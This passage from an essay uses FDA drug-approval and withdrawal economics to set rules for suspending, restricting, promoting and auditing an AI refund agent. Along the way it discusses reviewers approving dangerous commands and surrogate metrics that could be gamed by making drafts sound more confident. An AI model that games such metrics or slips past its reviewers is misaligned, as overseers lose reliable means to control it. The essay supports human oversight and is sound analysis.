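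The result also depends on who does the work during a suspension. If the shop has moved its refund staff to other jobs and must hire temporary workers at three times the cost, the agent saves $420 a week. That is more than the $350 a bad agent loses in extra mistakes, so suspending the agent would cost the shop money even if the alarm was correct. The shop would do better to repair the agent while it kept working.

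### The same choice for grants

Now suppose software nominates an agent for promotion, and p is the chance that it is unfit for the higher tier. L and V now measure the extra harm and the extra value at that tier. If the agent waits d days for a review, the expected cost is (1 − p)·V·d, the value that a fit agent would have added. If the shop promotes it at once and takes r days to review the decision, the expected cost is p·L·r. Waiting is better when

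p·L·r > (1 − p)·V·d

This is the earlier inequality with the two delays swapped. Whether the decision is to grant or revoke autonomy, letting the agent work alone loses p·L a day on average, and restricting it loses (1 − p)·V. If the delays are equal, the agent should spend the review in whichever state has the lower average loss, regardless of its previous tier.

If 5% of nominated agents are unfit and a review takes a week, making an agent wait costs $133 on average. Promoting it at once costs $10.50 if it handles $50 refunds and $168 if it handles $500 refunds. So the shop should follow the asymmetric rule for $500 refunds, suspending an agent on an alarm and promoting one only after a review. For $50 refunds, it would do better to promote the agent provisionally and to leave it working while someone checks an alarm.

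In practice the shop should still be somewhat more cautious about grants. It can estimate L at the current tier from its own records, but at a higher tier it has to guess, especially about fraud, so a cautious manager would guess high.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the review gets the right answer, but random mistakes by the reviewer matter less than one might expect. A bad agent that passes the review will do harm afterward whether or not the shop suspended it first, so the mistake adds the same amount of harm under both policies.

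The comparison changes if the reviewer tends to leave an agent's status unchanged. Suppose that after a one-day review the reviewer wrongly leaves half of the bad agents working, or a tenth of the good ones suspended, for another 90 days. The average d becomes 46 days and the average r becomes 10, so at p = 5% the required ratio falls from 19 to about 4. There is some reason to expect reviewers to behave this way, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands.

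Other reviewers may err towards restriction. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from the free-market advocacy group FEE, argues that newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while nobody can identify the people who died because a good one was unavailable. A manager who restores an agent takes a personal risk similar to that of a regulator who approves a drug. If managers caught every bad agent but left half of the good ones suspended for another 90 days, the required ratio would rise to 874.

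The formula also treats harm as accruing at a steady rate. If an agent leaks the customer database in its first minute, suspending it an hour later achieves little, and only a check before the action could have prevented the leak. But if the bank can recall refunds for 24 hours, the shop can review the agent's refunds before deciding whether to suspend it, and will lose almost nothing if the review ends within the day.

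Some harm also can't be undone. The shop can absorb a few hundred dollars in mistaken refunds, but not the loss of the only copy of its accounts. Average losses are a poor guide when a single loss could close the business, so the shop should suspend the agent on weaker evidence than the formula requires, or never let it delete those files without human approval.

Revoking an agent's autonomy can also be costly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clear only after they have begun, when undoing them is expensive. Their main example is a merger, since the combined companies are expensive to separate. They work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision. A shop that dismisses its refund staff after promoting an agent would also find the change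 expensive to undo, so it should want more evidence before dismissing them than before a promotion it can reverse in seconds.

### How much evidence to approve and to withdraw

So far the shop has had one alarm and one decision. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product about which evidence keeps arriving. The product is either good or bad for society, and each result raises or lowers the probability that it is good. Before approval, testing costs money, but the product yields neither benefit nor harm. After approval, evidence arrives at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm every day it stays on sale.

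The best policy in the model has three thresholds for that probability. The developer abandons testing if the probability falls to s*, the regulator approves the product once the probability reaches S*, and the regulator withdraws an approved product if the probability falls to z*. The order is s* ≤ z* ≤ S*, so a product needs stronger evidence to enter the market than to stay there. This supports hysteresis without treating caution as valuable in itself. The regulator can wait for another test before approving a product, whereas withdrawing it ends both its benefits and the flow of evidence.

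With the shop's $50 refunds, the expected daily value of letting the agent issue refunds on its own becomes negative once the probability that it is good drops below 60%. In the model, it is worth keeping the agent working a little longer, because withdrawal is permanent and the next few results might be reassuring. The shop can act sooner because a demoted agent still drafts refunds, employees still learn from the drafts, and the agent can return.

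Aviation regulators also suspend and restore permission to fly. As Henry and colleagues recount, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration grounded the DC-10 airliner in 1979 after a crash in Chicago killed more than 270 people. Investigators blamed maintenance, not the aircraft's structure, and the DC-10 flew again.

In the model, it also matters who pays for the harm. An unregulated firm that earns the same income from good and bad products would sell at once and never withdraw. Making the firm pay for all the harm solves this problem if it also receives all the benefit. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability leads the firm to give up testing too early, launch too late and withdraw too soon. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend no liability for products with large benefits to others, such as drugs, with somewhat lenient thresholds for both approval and withdrawal.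 Where the benefits to others are small, they would use liability to discourage excessive experimentation.

A company can have the same problem internally. The team that runs the refund agent may get the credit for automation while the finance department pays for the wrongful refunds. Charging those refunds to the team's budget would make the team more willing to report a fault. But if most of the savings go to other departments, charging the team for every mistake might lead it to abandon a useful agent.

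### Errors worth accepting

The required evidence should also vary with what people lose by waiting. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept for each of 25 major causes of death in the United States. The usual limit is 2.5%, regardless of the disease.

They measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving an ineffective drug exposes each patient to side effects, which they rated at 0.07 for every disease. Rejecting an effective drug leaves each patient with the disease, whose severity they estimated from deaths and disability. They then chose the trial size and standard of evidence that together minimised the expected harm.

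| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, so the best rule accepts a much higher chance of approving a useless drug. The best trial is also smaller, because each additional participant delays an effective drug for everyone else. The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the best chance of approving a useless drug at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

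The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The 2015 calculation assumes that half of the drugs entering these trials work, although only 25 to 30% of drugs move on from Phase 3. A lower chance of success would justify stricter limits. Side effects also differ greatly between drugs. But the ranking of diseases depends less on these assumptions, and it is a reason not to use one error limit for every task an agent does. For example, a shop might reasonably accept a higher error rate for delivery estimates than for refunds.

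Montazerhodjat and Lo also run the calculation backwards to find the harms that would justify an existing rule. A standard trial with a 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be best for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases. The shop can check its own rules the same way. Suppose it suspends an agent at every alarm, although only one alarm in twenty is real. That rule is justified only if a bad agent does at least 19 times as much harm as a good one does good, but for $50 refunds the ratio is 1.5.

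Delay is easy to leave out of such estimates because nobody is billed for it. According to a review in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law requiring proof of a drug's effectiveness cost consumers a net $250 million to $500 million a year, or 5 to 10% of their drug spending. His estimate excluded both the disasters the law prevented and the delays it caused to important new drugs. Peltzman thought that including them would probably increase the loss, but considered such rare events too uncertain to add to the total.

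The best-known example of delay is the beta blocker, a type of drug given to people who have had a heart attack. Econlib reports that Europeans could get beta blockers in 1967 and Americans only in 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause cancer and ordered animal studies. Critics estimated that the drugs would save at least 10,000 lives a year. Whether the FDA was wrong depends partly on how likely the cancer risk seemed at the time. If the critics' estimate was even roughly right, the suspected risk had to be large and fairly probable to justify a nine-year delay. By contrast, *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

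An organisation can track the cost of waiting by recording how long each agent nominated for more autonomy waits and how many hours employees spend on approvals in the meantime. For the refund agent, that cost is only $20 a day.

### What kept four drugs away

In the inequality, r is the time a good agent stays suspended. Withdrawn drugs that regulators later allowed back on the market show what can lengthen that time. They are a favourable sample because most drugs withdrawn for safety, such as the painkiller Vioxx, never return.

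Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, was off the market for about fifteen months. The manufacturer withdrew it in February 2005, three months after its approval, because three trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains that trials could resume a year later, after earlier participants were re-examined and no further cases were found. Katz, an FDA neurology official, says the company reviewed every adverse event in its trial database and sought brain scans where the records were unclear. An advisory committee and a new safety programme took another four months.

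The alarm over Tysabri was justified, and the FDA expected more deaths after allowing the drug back, a decision it called "rare", according to FDAnews (2006). But California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reports that the drug was about twice as effective as the alternatives at preventing relapses. The FDA therefore restored it for patients who had not done well on other treatments, and only as their sole drug for the disease. Doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres had to register. Patients needed a brain scan beforehand and examinations at three months, at six months and every six months after that.

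Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, took nineteen months to return to the market, and for the first thirteen the FDA had no application to consider. GlaxoSmithKline withdrew it in November 2000, nine months after approval. By then the FDA had at least 49 reports of ischaemic colitis, an inflammation caused by poor blood flow to the bowel, and 21 of serious complications of constipation. Some patients had died. According to *Bowel drug to go back on market*, patients pleaded for the drug in letters, calls and public testimony, and in December 2001 the company applied to bring it back. The FDA agreed in June 2002. California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market* calls this the first time the agency had let a drug return after it was withdrawn for safety reasons.

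Lotronex returned to the market with restricted distribution and a programme for enrolling doctors. From 2010, patients had to sign a form acknowledging the risks, and pharmacies could fill only prescriptions with a special sticker. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* records that the agency dropped the sticker and made doctors' training voluntary in 2016, then ended the programme after reports of harm stayed stable.

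Mylotarg, a leukaemia drug given accelerated approval in 2000, was off the market for seven years because its return required new evidence. According to *Antibody Therapies for Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, the drug did not improve survival in the trial meant to confirm its benefit, and 5.5% of patients who received it with chemotherapy died during the first stage of treatment, compared with 1.4% of those who received chemotherapy alone. Pfizer withdrew it in 2010.

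When the drug returned in September 2017, the FDA approved it at a lower dose and for different patients. *US FDA–accelerated approvals and subsequent withdrawals* gives the old regimen as two doses of 9 mg per square metre of body surface, at least two weeks apart, and the new one as three doses of 3 mg within a week. In a trial of 271 people, those who received the lower dose with chemotherapy went a median of 17.3 months without a relapse or other setback, compared with 9.5 months on chemotherapy alone (FDA, 2017). The alarm about the old regimen was justified, so the seven years before the drug's return were the time it took to establish a better one.

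Of the four cases, the diabetes drug Avandia comes closest to a false alarm. In 2007, a combined analysis of many trials found a 43% higher risk of heart attack and a 64% higher risk of cardiovascular death (BioCentury, *Avandia rosiglitazone regulatory update*). The FDA left the drug on the market but in 2010 restricted it to certified doctors and patients. A re-analysis of a large trial then found no increased risk compared with standard diabetes drugs. The FDA lifted the restrictions in November 2013, saying its concern was "considerably reduced" (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). The rest of the safety programme, which by then consisted of training for doctors, ended in December 2015 (FDA, 2015).

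The FDA lifted its restrictions on Avandia after three years, but patients did not necessarily return to the drug. AJMC's *FDA lifts Avandia restrictions but most find action moot* reported no word from GlaxoSmithKline on whether it would market the drug again in the United States. An agent's users may also stay away. If employees find another way to handle refunds during a long suspension, the shop keeps losing V after the manager restores the agent, so r should include the time until the work returns to the agent.

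The shop can shorten each of these delays. With complete logs, it can take an afternoon to search thousands of old refunds for the fault that set off an alarm. Tysabri's manufacturer spent months on a similar search among patients. The shop can also start a review automatically, so that a suspended agent doesn't have to wait for its team to apply for one. If the agent really was at fault, the shop cannot avoid Mylotarg's delay, because a repaired agent needs a new record, but that delay doesn't count towards r, which covers only false alarms.

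### Stopping part of the work

Avandia's restrictions and Tysabri's return to a narrower group of patients were both partial demotions. Restricting part of an agent's work is worthwhile when that part contains most of the danger and little of the value.

Suppose all seven of the bad refund agent's extra mistakes each week involve one courier, whose parcels account for 20 of the 200 refunds. Requiring an employee to approve those 20 takes 40 minutes a week and costs $14, or $2 a day. If the alarm is real, this check prevents $350 a week of wrongful refunds, a net saving of $48 a day. L/V rises from 1.5 to 24. At p = 5%, the shop should therefore restrict the courier's refunds immediately, even though suspending the whole agent would be a mistake.

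The shop needs to know where the fault lies to do this. If the alarm is only a rise in total disputes, a person may have to read the cases first. A trigger that counts disputes separately for each courier would find the fault sooner, but each count would be based on fewer refunds, so the trigger would fire by chance more often.

### Clinical holds

The FDA can already suspend a drug trial first and review it afterwards, though a person decides when to do so. Its order, called a clinical hold, delays a proposed trial of an experimental drug or suspends one in progress. The agency tries to settle the problem with the company beforehand unless patients face immediate and serious risk, and it can give the order by telephone. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the trial then cannot recruit anyone new, and patients already taking the drug normally stop unless the agency lets them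 continue for their own safety.

When the FDA wrote its rules in 1987, some commenters asked for 48 hours' notice of a hold on a trial, and one wanted holds imposed for reasons other than safety to be delayed until the company had exhausted its appeals. The agency refused. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that reviewers have little time before a trial begins and that a trial can later change direction without advance notice, so they need a quick and informal way to impose holds. FDA's later *Guidance for Industry and Clinical Investigators* adds that formal action against a researcher for misconduct may come too late to protect the people in that researcher's trials.

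Permanent measures require more procedure than temporary ones. Under rules published in the eCFR, the FDA normally gives a company written notice and 30 days to explain or correct the problem before ending its permission to test a drug. The FDA can skip that step only if people's health is in immediate and substantial danger.

So the same agency suspends first during trials, but once a drug is on sale, it usually has to offer a hearing before acting. The inequality may explain this difference. An experimental drug has no proven benefit and relatively few patients, so V is low, while a marketed drug may have millions of patients who depend on it. By the same reasoning, a shop could suspend an agent on trial at the first alarm but would look more carefully before stopping one that handles 5,000 refunds a week.

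FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for the agency's staff, sets out how a hold ends:

- Only a division director, or someone acting as one, can impose or lift it.
- Within 30 days of imposing it, the FDA must send the company its specific reasons and the steps needed to address them.
- When the company replies, staff have 14 days to tell it if the reply is incomplete.
- Once a complete reply arrives, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold, keep it or replace it with a partial one.

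A partial hold stops some trials, or parts of a trial, and lets others go on. This lets the agency restore a drug in stages, as a shop might allow $50 refunds again before $500 ones. The company knows from the list of steps what would end the hold. Critics said nobody knew what would end the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5. Congress set the deadline for the agency to answer a company's complete reply, according to Federal Register (1998).

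These deadlines do not limit the whole suspension, because the company may need months to prepare its reply. If every trial of a drug stays on hold for a year, the FDA may classify the application as inactive. Waiting for the company's reply is reasonable when something needs fixing. But if only one alarm in twenty is real, nineteen of every twenty suspended agents have nothing to fix, so their teams have no fix to report. The shop's deadline should therefore run from the moment of suspension. A named reviewer could have one working day to read the cases behind the alarm and either restore the agent or list what must change.

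The rule also has to cover missed deadlines. When FDA staff miss theirs, they must tell the company why and discuss how the review is going, but the trial cannot restart until the agency permits it. Restoring an agent automatically would put more pressure on the reviewer, but it makes little sense if the shop was right to suspend the agent, because a missed deadline is not new evidence that the agent is sound. The alarm should pass to a second reviewer while the agent stays suspended.

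An exception is justified if waiting becomes more expensive than letting the agent work. With $500 refunds and p = 5%, letting the agent work costs an expected $24 a day and suspending it costs $19. If employees fall behind and the growing queue of unpaid customers raises V from $20 to $26 a day, suspending the agent costs almost $25, and restoring it becomes slightly cheaper. The second reviewer should then be allowed to restore it before the review is complete, perhaps with a lower cap.

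## What accelerated approval shows about granting early and checking later

For $50 refunds, the earlier calculation favoured promoting an agent at once and reviewing the decision afterwards, assuming the review takes place. Making the agent wait a week costs the shop $133 on average, while promoting it immediately costs $1.50 a day until the review, so immediate promotion is cheaper only if the review comes within 89 days. For $500 refunds, the limit is five and a half days. The FDA has granted drug companies early approval on similar terms since 1992, and its records show how often the later review is delayed and how little it sometimes proves.

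### The terms of the bargain

The FDA created accelerated approval in response to the AIDS epidemic, when its usual trial requirements were delaying drugs for people with a fatal disease. Congress wrote the pathway into law in 2012. By the end of 2021 the agency had used it 278 times, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022). That count includes some drugs more than once, because the FDA approves each use of a drug separately. Infectious diseases accounted for 65% of the approvals in the first ten years, and cancer for 83% in the last ten.

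When the FDA grants an accelerated approval, it agrees with the company on dates for completing the confirmatory trial and submitting the final report. If the trial confirms a benefit, the agency converts the approval to a regular one. If not, the company or the agency can withdraw the drug or the indication.

Until then, the approval rests on the surrogate endpoint. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a good surrogate must predict how a treatment will change the outcome patients care about, not just correlate with it. The share of drafts that employees accept unedited could fail this test. If the shop rewrote the agent's instructions to make its drafts sound more confident, employees might accept more of them even though the refunds were no more accurate. A surrogate may also leave out harm. Tumour shrinkage does not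 show how many patients the treatment will injure, whereas a trial that measures survival captures both the benefit and the harm.

The FDA has sometimes accepted very weak surrogate evidence. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because the drug raised patients' levels of dystrophin, the muscle protein they lack. Key FDA staff thought a level of at least 10% of normal would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but patients in the trials had less than 1%. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory evidence and still sells the drug. In November 2025 it published trials of two similar drugs, which found no significant difference from placebo in patients' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks. Sarepta still plans to seek full approval for both drugs.

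The inspector general of the U.S. health department later examined 24 accelerated approvals and, in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, identified problems with three. The FDA had granted all three despite concerns among its own reviewers or advisers. Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late.

### How many approvals the FDA confirmed

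Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed all 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By the end of August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61%) to full approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still open. The median time was 3.10 years to conversion and 3.82 years to withdrawal.

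Other researchers have reported quite different percentages. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90 cancer indications from 2012 to 2020. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes a study by Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim that followed 46 indications for at least five years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) counts only approvals that relied on trials without a comparison group.

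| Study | Approvals | Status at | Converted | Withdrawn | Open | Converted, leaving out open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278 for all diseases, 1992–2021 | December 2021 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 81% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 for cancer, 1992–2022 | August 2024 | 61% | 18% | 20% | 77% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 for cancer, 2012–2020 | November 2024 | 57% | 18% | 26% | 76% |
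| Cliff and colleagues, in AACR | 46 for cancer, 2013–2017 | At least five years after approval | 63% | 22% | 15% | 74% |
| Du and colleagues | 161 for cancer, without a comparison group, 1992–2025 | August 2025 | 44% | 14% | 42% | 76% |

The share of approvals converted ranges from 44% to 63%, mainly because the studies include different numbers of recent approvals. Du and colleagues studied a group that runs to 2025, in which 14% had been withdrawn and 42% were still open. Among decided cases, the share converted was between 74% and 81% in every group. The figures by decade from Beakes-Read and colleagues show the same effect. The FDA had converted 85% of approvals from the first decade, 75% from the second and 31% from the third, but most approvals from the third decade were still open. Among decided cases, the shares were 88%, 79% and 78%.

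The withdrawal rate also depends on the denominator. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers almost the same cancer approvals as Tibau and colleagues, but counts 167 approvals and 31 withdrawals. Those withdrawals are 19% of all the approvals and 23% of those with an outcome.

Drugs for other diseases have fared somewhat better. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 approvals from 1992 to 2018, of which the FDA converted three-quarters to regular approval. Only one was withdrawn for lack of evidence that the drug worked, more than eleven years after approval. The researchers attribute the difference partly to longer follow-up and partly to the weaker design of early cancer trials.

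### What counted as confirmation

The FDA sometimes converts an approval without evidence that the drug helps patients live longer or better. Of the 46 indications that Cliff and colleagues followed, the agency converted 29 (63%), but only 20 (43%) showed a clinical benefit, so it converted at least nine that had not shown one. The count of 20 could be too high or too low. Seven indications still had trials in progress, and Oncology Nursing News' *Less than half of recently approved cancer drugs show a clinical benefit* explains that the researchers used other published results for these, which may have overstated the benefit. Larger or longer trials might also find benefits that the first ones missed.

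One reason for the gap is that a company can often confirm one surrogate with another. Cliff and colleagues examined 48 conversions among approvals granted from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 44% were based on progression-free survival (the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies), 40% on longer overall survival, and 14% on tumour response. The FDA converted the remaining approval despite a negative confirmatory trial. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs, 23 of which had confirmatory trials with only surrogate endpoints as their main measures.

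Tibau and colleagues found longer overall survival in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials that led to conversion. They also graded 98 of the trials on a European scale that takes account of survival, side effects and quality of life, and found a high benefit in 47%, an intermediate one in 30% and a low one in 23%. These results are better than the survival figure alone suggests, but almost a quarter of the graded trials led to conversion despite showing only a low benefit.

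In less aggressive cancers, survival is not always the best test of a drug, because later treatments can obscure its effect. Cliff recommends collecting good data on quality of life in these cases, but few companies seem to have done so. Only 35 of the 102 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

The check may also cover different patients from the original approval. In 62% of conversions, the regular approval was for a different use, most often an earlier stage of treatment for the same cancer. If a trial in the new group fails, doctors may still not know whether the drug helps the group it was first approved for. The shop would have the same problem if it let an agent refund damaged goods and then audited only its refunds for late parcels.

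Cliff points out that the FDA loses much of its leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because it then has more trouble getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug. A manager who makes an agent's temporary autonomy permanent after a weak audit loses leverage in the same way.

### Late trials and slow confirmation

More than half of confirmatory trials miss their deadlines. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined the trials that the FDA required for approvals from January 2012 to July 2021. Of the 100 trials completed or due by September 15, 2021, 54 were late. Companies had satisfied 27 of the late requirements, a median of one year after the deadline, and had withdrawn the indication in three cases. The other 24 trials were unfinished and a median of 1.8 years overdue. Among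 cancer trials, 39 of 84 were late, compared with 15 of 16 for other diseases.

The deadlines were not especially tight. Companies had a median of 3.5 years from approval, and *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* notes that the FDA allowed nine years for the trial of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug it approved in 2021.

Concern about Aduhelm also led to HHS OIG's September 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that were past their original completion dates, four of them by more than five years, according to CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*. This 34% rate is lower than the 54% Deshmukh and colleagues found because it includes trials not yet due and excludes those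 that finished late.

The inspector general estimated that from 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main U.S. public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials. Pink Sheet's *OIG Accelerated Approval Report Spotlights Financial Costs Ahead Of Congressional Debate* describes these as trials unfinished after their original target dates. Some of the drugs may work, so the figure is not an estimate of waste.

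Whether a trial is on time also depends on which deadline is used. Beakes-Read and colleagues, at the drug company Amgen, looked at 30 approvals that had been open for more than 3.2 years and classed 22 as on time. But 12 of those were on time only by revised dates, so ten of the 30 were keeping to the original schedule. Some extensions were reasonable. In four cancer trials, patients' disease was progressing more slowly than expected, so the researchers had to wait for enough cases to analyse.

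Studies that the FDA orders after other kinds of approval also run late. An analysis by KFF Health News, a health policy news service, found hundreds of drug and medical device studies behind schedule (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). In 2021, for example, the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although agency experts thought approval would be a mistake, partly because safety data were limited. The FDA required a safety study of 300 patients, but only 21 had enrolled by the fall of 2025. Meanwhile, the agency identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, a harm that the study should have helped to assess.

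Slow confirmation is a warning sign about a drug. Tibau and colleagues found that the median time from accelerated to regular approval was 2.15 years for drugs that extended survival and 3.70 years for those that did not. Drugs that carried a boxed warning at accelerated approval took 4.61 years, compared with 2.90 for the rest. The drugs still awaiting a decision may therefore succeed less often than the decided cases, three-quarters of which succeeded. Robles's argument that a missing result is not evidence of failure needs qualifying, because a long delay is evidence against a large benefit.

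Part of the reason is that researchers need less data to detect a large effect. Suppose the shop compares an agent's refunds with employees' refunds, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If employees get 1% wrong and the agent gets 4.5% wrong, the shop needs about 340 refunds from each, but if the agent gets 2% wrong, the shop needs about 2,300 from each.

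The delays also mean patients spend longer on the less useful drugs. In the breast cancer approvals that Naci and colleagues studied, early access lasted an average of 16 months for uses that extended survival and 36 months for those that did not. Across all cancers in 2020, about 26% of Medicare patients with early access were taking drugs for uses that were later withdrawn.

### What patients gained

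Defenders of accelerated approval accept that some drugs will fail. Beakes-Read and colleagues call these failures an expected trade-off for giving seriously ill people faster access, and argue that Congress should not redesign the programme around a few bad cases. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit the programme with early access to HIV drugs and to Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says the programme brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. For non-cancer drugs, it saved about four and a half years on average.

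Naci and colleagues estimated how many years of life older Americans with cancer gained from early access. They combined trial results with records of how many Medicare patients used each drug from its accelerated approval until its conversion, its withdrawal or the end of 2020. About 178,700 patients gained roughly 76,200 years of life, an average of five months each. But three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. Of the 90 indications, 41 produced no gain and four produced a loss.

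Early access cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. A common American standard for good value is $100,000 to $150,000. The estimate may understate the benefit of some drugs, because Naci and colleagues assumed no gain where survival data were missing. But it may overstate the benefit of others, because when records did not show which use a drug was prescribed for, they assumed a use that extended survival if the drug had one.

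These results support granting some approvals early. If nobody can identify the few exceptional drugs in advance, the FDA may have to accept many disappointing ones to get the exceptional ones to patients sooner. The results also support checking faster. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life fell by about a third, to $179,000.

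The defence is weaker for the shop's agent, because there is no comparable chance that it will bring an exceptional benefit. A good refund agent saves $20 a day, no matter how early the shop promotes it.

### Starting the trial before approval

The FDA's power to withdraw a drug over a neglected confirmatory trial dates from the original accelerated approval rules, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025). But using that power would take the drug away from patients, some of whom might be benefiting. The agency has easier leverage before it approves the drug, because the company still wants that approval.

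In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. The FDA had already begun to demand this of some companies. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur, the director of the agency's cancer centre, went further and said he would refuse accelerated approval without a trial under way, even if the drug appeared safe and effective.

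In FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance, the agency sets out three conditions:

- The trial has a target completion date consistent with prompt and diligent work.
- The company's progress gives reason to expect that it will finish on time.
- Patients have begun to enrol.

Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* adds that enrolment must generally have begun in the part of the trial that will test the benefit, though the FDA sets no minimum number of patients. Fierce Pharma's *FDA looks to clarify confirmatory trial mandate for accelerated approvals* reports that, as exceptions, some drugs may not need a confirmatory trial, while others should have a fully enrolled one before approval.

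Early enrolment matters because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial, where they might receive the older treatment or a placebo instead. Manufacturers who spoke to Kaltenboeck and colleagues largely welcomed the new requirement for this reason.

A company can go further and use a single trial for both decisions. It randomly assigns patients to the new drug or the usual treatment, seeks accelerated approval on an early measure such as tumour response, and keeps following the same patients to see which group lives longer. The confirmatory evidence comes from a trial that already has its patients and comparison group. The shop could similarly judge an agent first on whether employees accept its refund decisions, then follow those refunds for two months to see which prove fraudulent.

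The best evidence for starting early comes from before the reform. Tibau and colleagues found that a confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval for 81 of the 102 converted indications. Those 81 took a median of 2.78 years to convert, compared with 5.59 years for the other 21. The early start may not have caused the whole difference, because companies may start sooner when they have a promising drug. A trial that starts two years earlier will also finish two years sooner after approval even if it takes just as long, but this still shortens the time that patients spend on an unconfirmed drug. However, if the FDA has to delay an approval until enrolment begins, patients lose some early access.

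It is too soon to tell how much the reform has helped. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024. Much of the later period came before the reform, and recent averages are misleadingly low because they leave out approvals that will take longer to resolve. Among the approvals from 2013 to 2017 that Cliff and colleagues followed for at least five years, conversion times rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. With a typical deadline of 3.5 years, even trials for drugs approved in early 2023 would not have come due until mid-2026.

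### Booking the audit before raising the cap

An organisation can apply the FDA's newer rule to its agents by arranging and paying for the follow-up test before it grants autonomy. Suppose the shop's manager wants to let an agent issue $50 refunds alone and to audit 500 of them afterwards. The audit takes about 17 hours, or $350 of staff time. Before granting this autonomy, the manager should set aside the money, name the auditor, reserve the hours and write down the error rate the agent must meet. By then, the auditor should also have checked the first few dozen drafts to show that the records are complete and the work is feasible.

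This preparation is worth a short delay. If 5% of nominated agents are unfit, keeping the agent at its old tier for three more days costs $57 on average, while a 60-day delay to the audit costs $90. With $500 refunds, that audit delay costs $288 even if a careful review before the grant has reduced the share of unfit agents to 1%.

The audit should measure whether refunds of the kinds covered by the grant were right. Counting how many decisions employees accepted would only confirm one surrogate with another. If the audit is postponed, the manager should keep the original due date on file so that an audit on its third extension does not appear to be on time.

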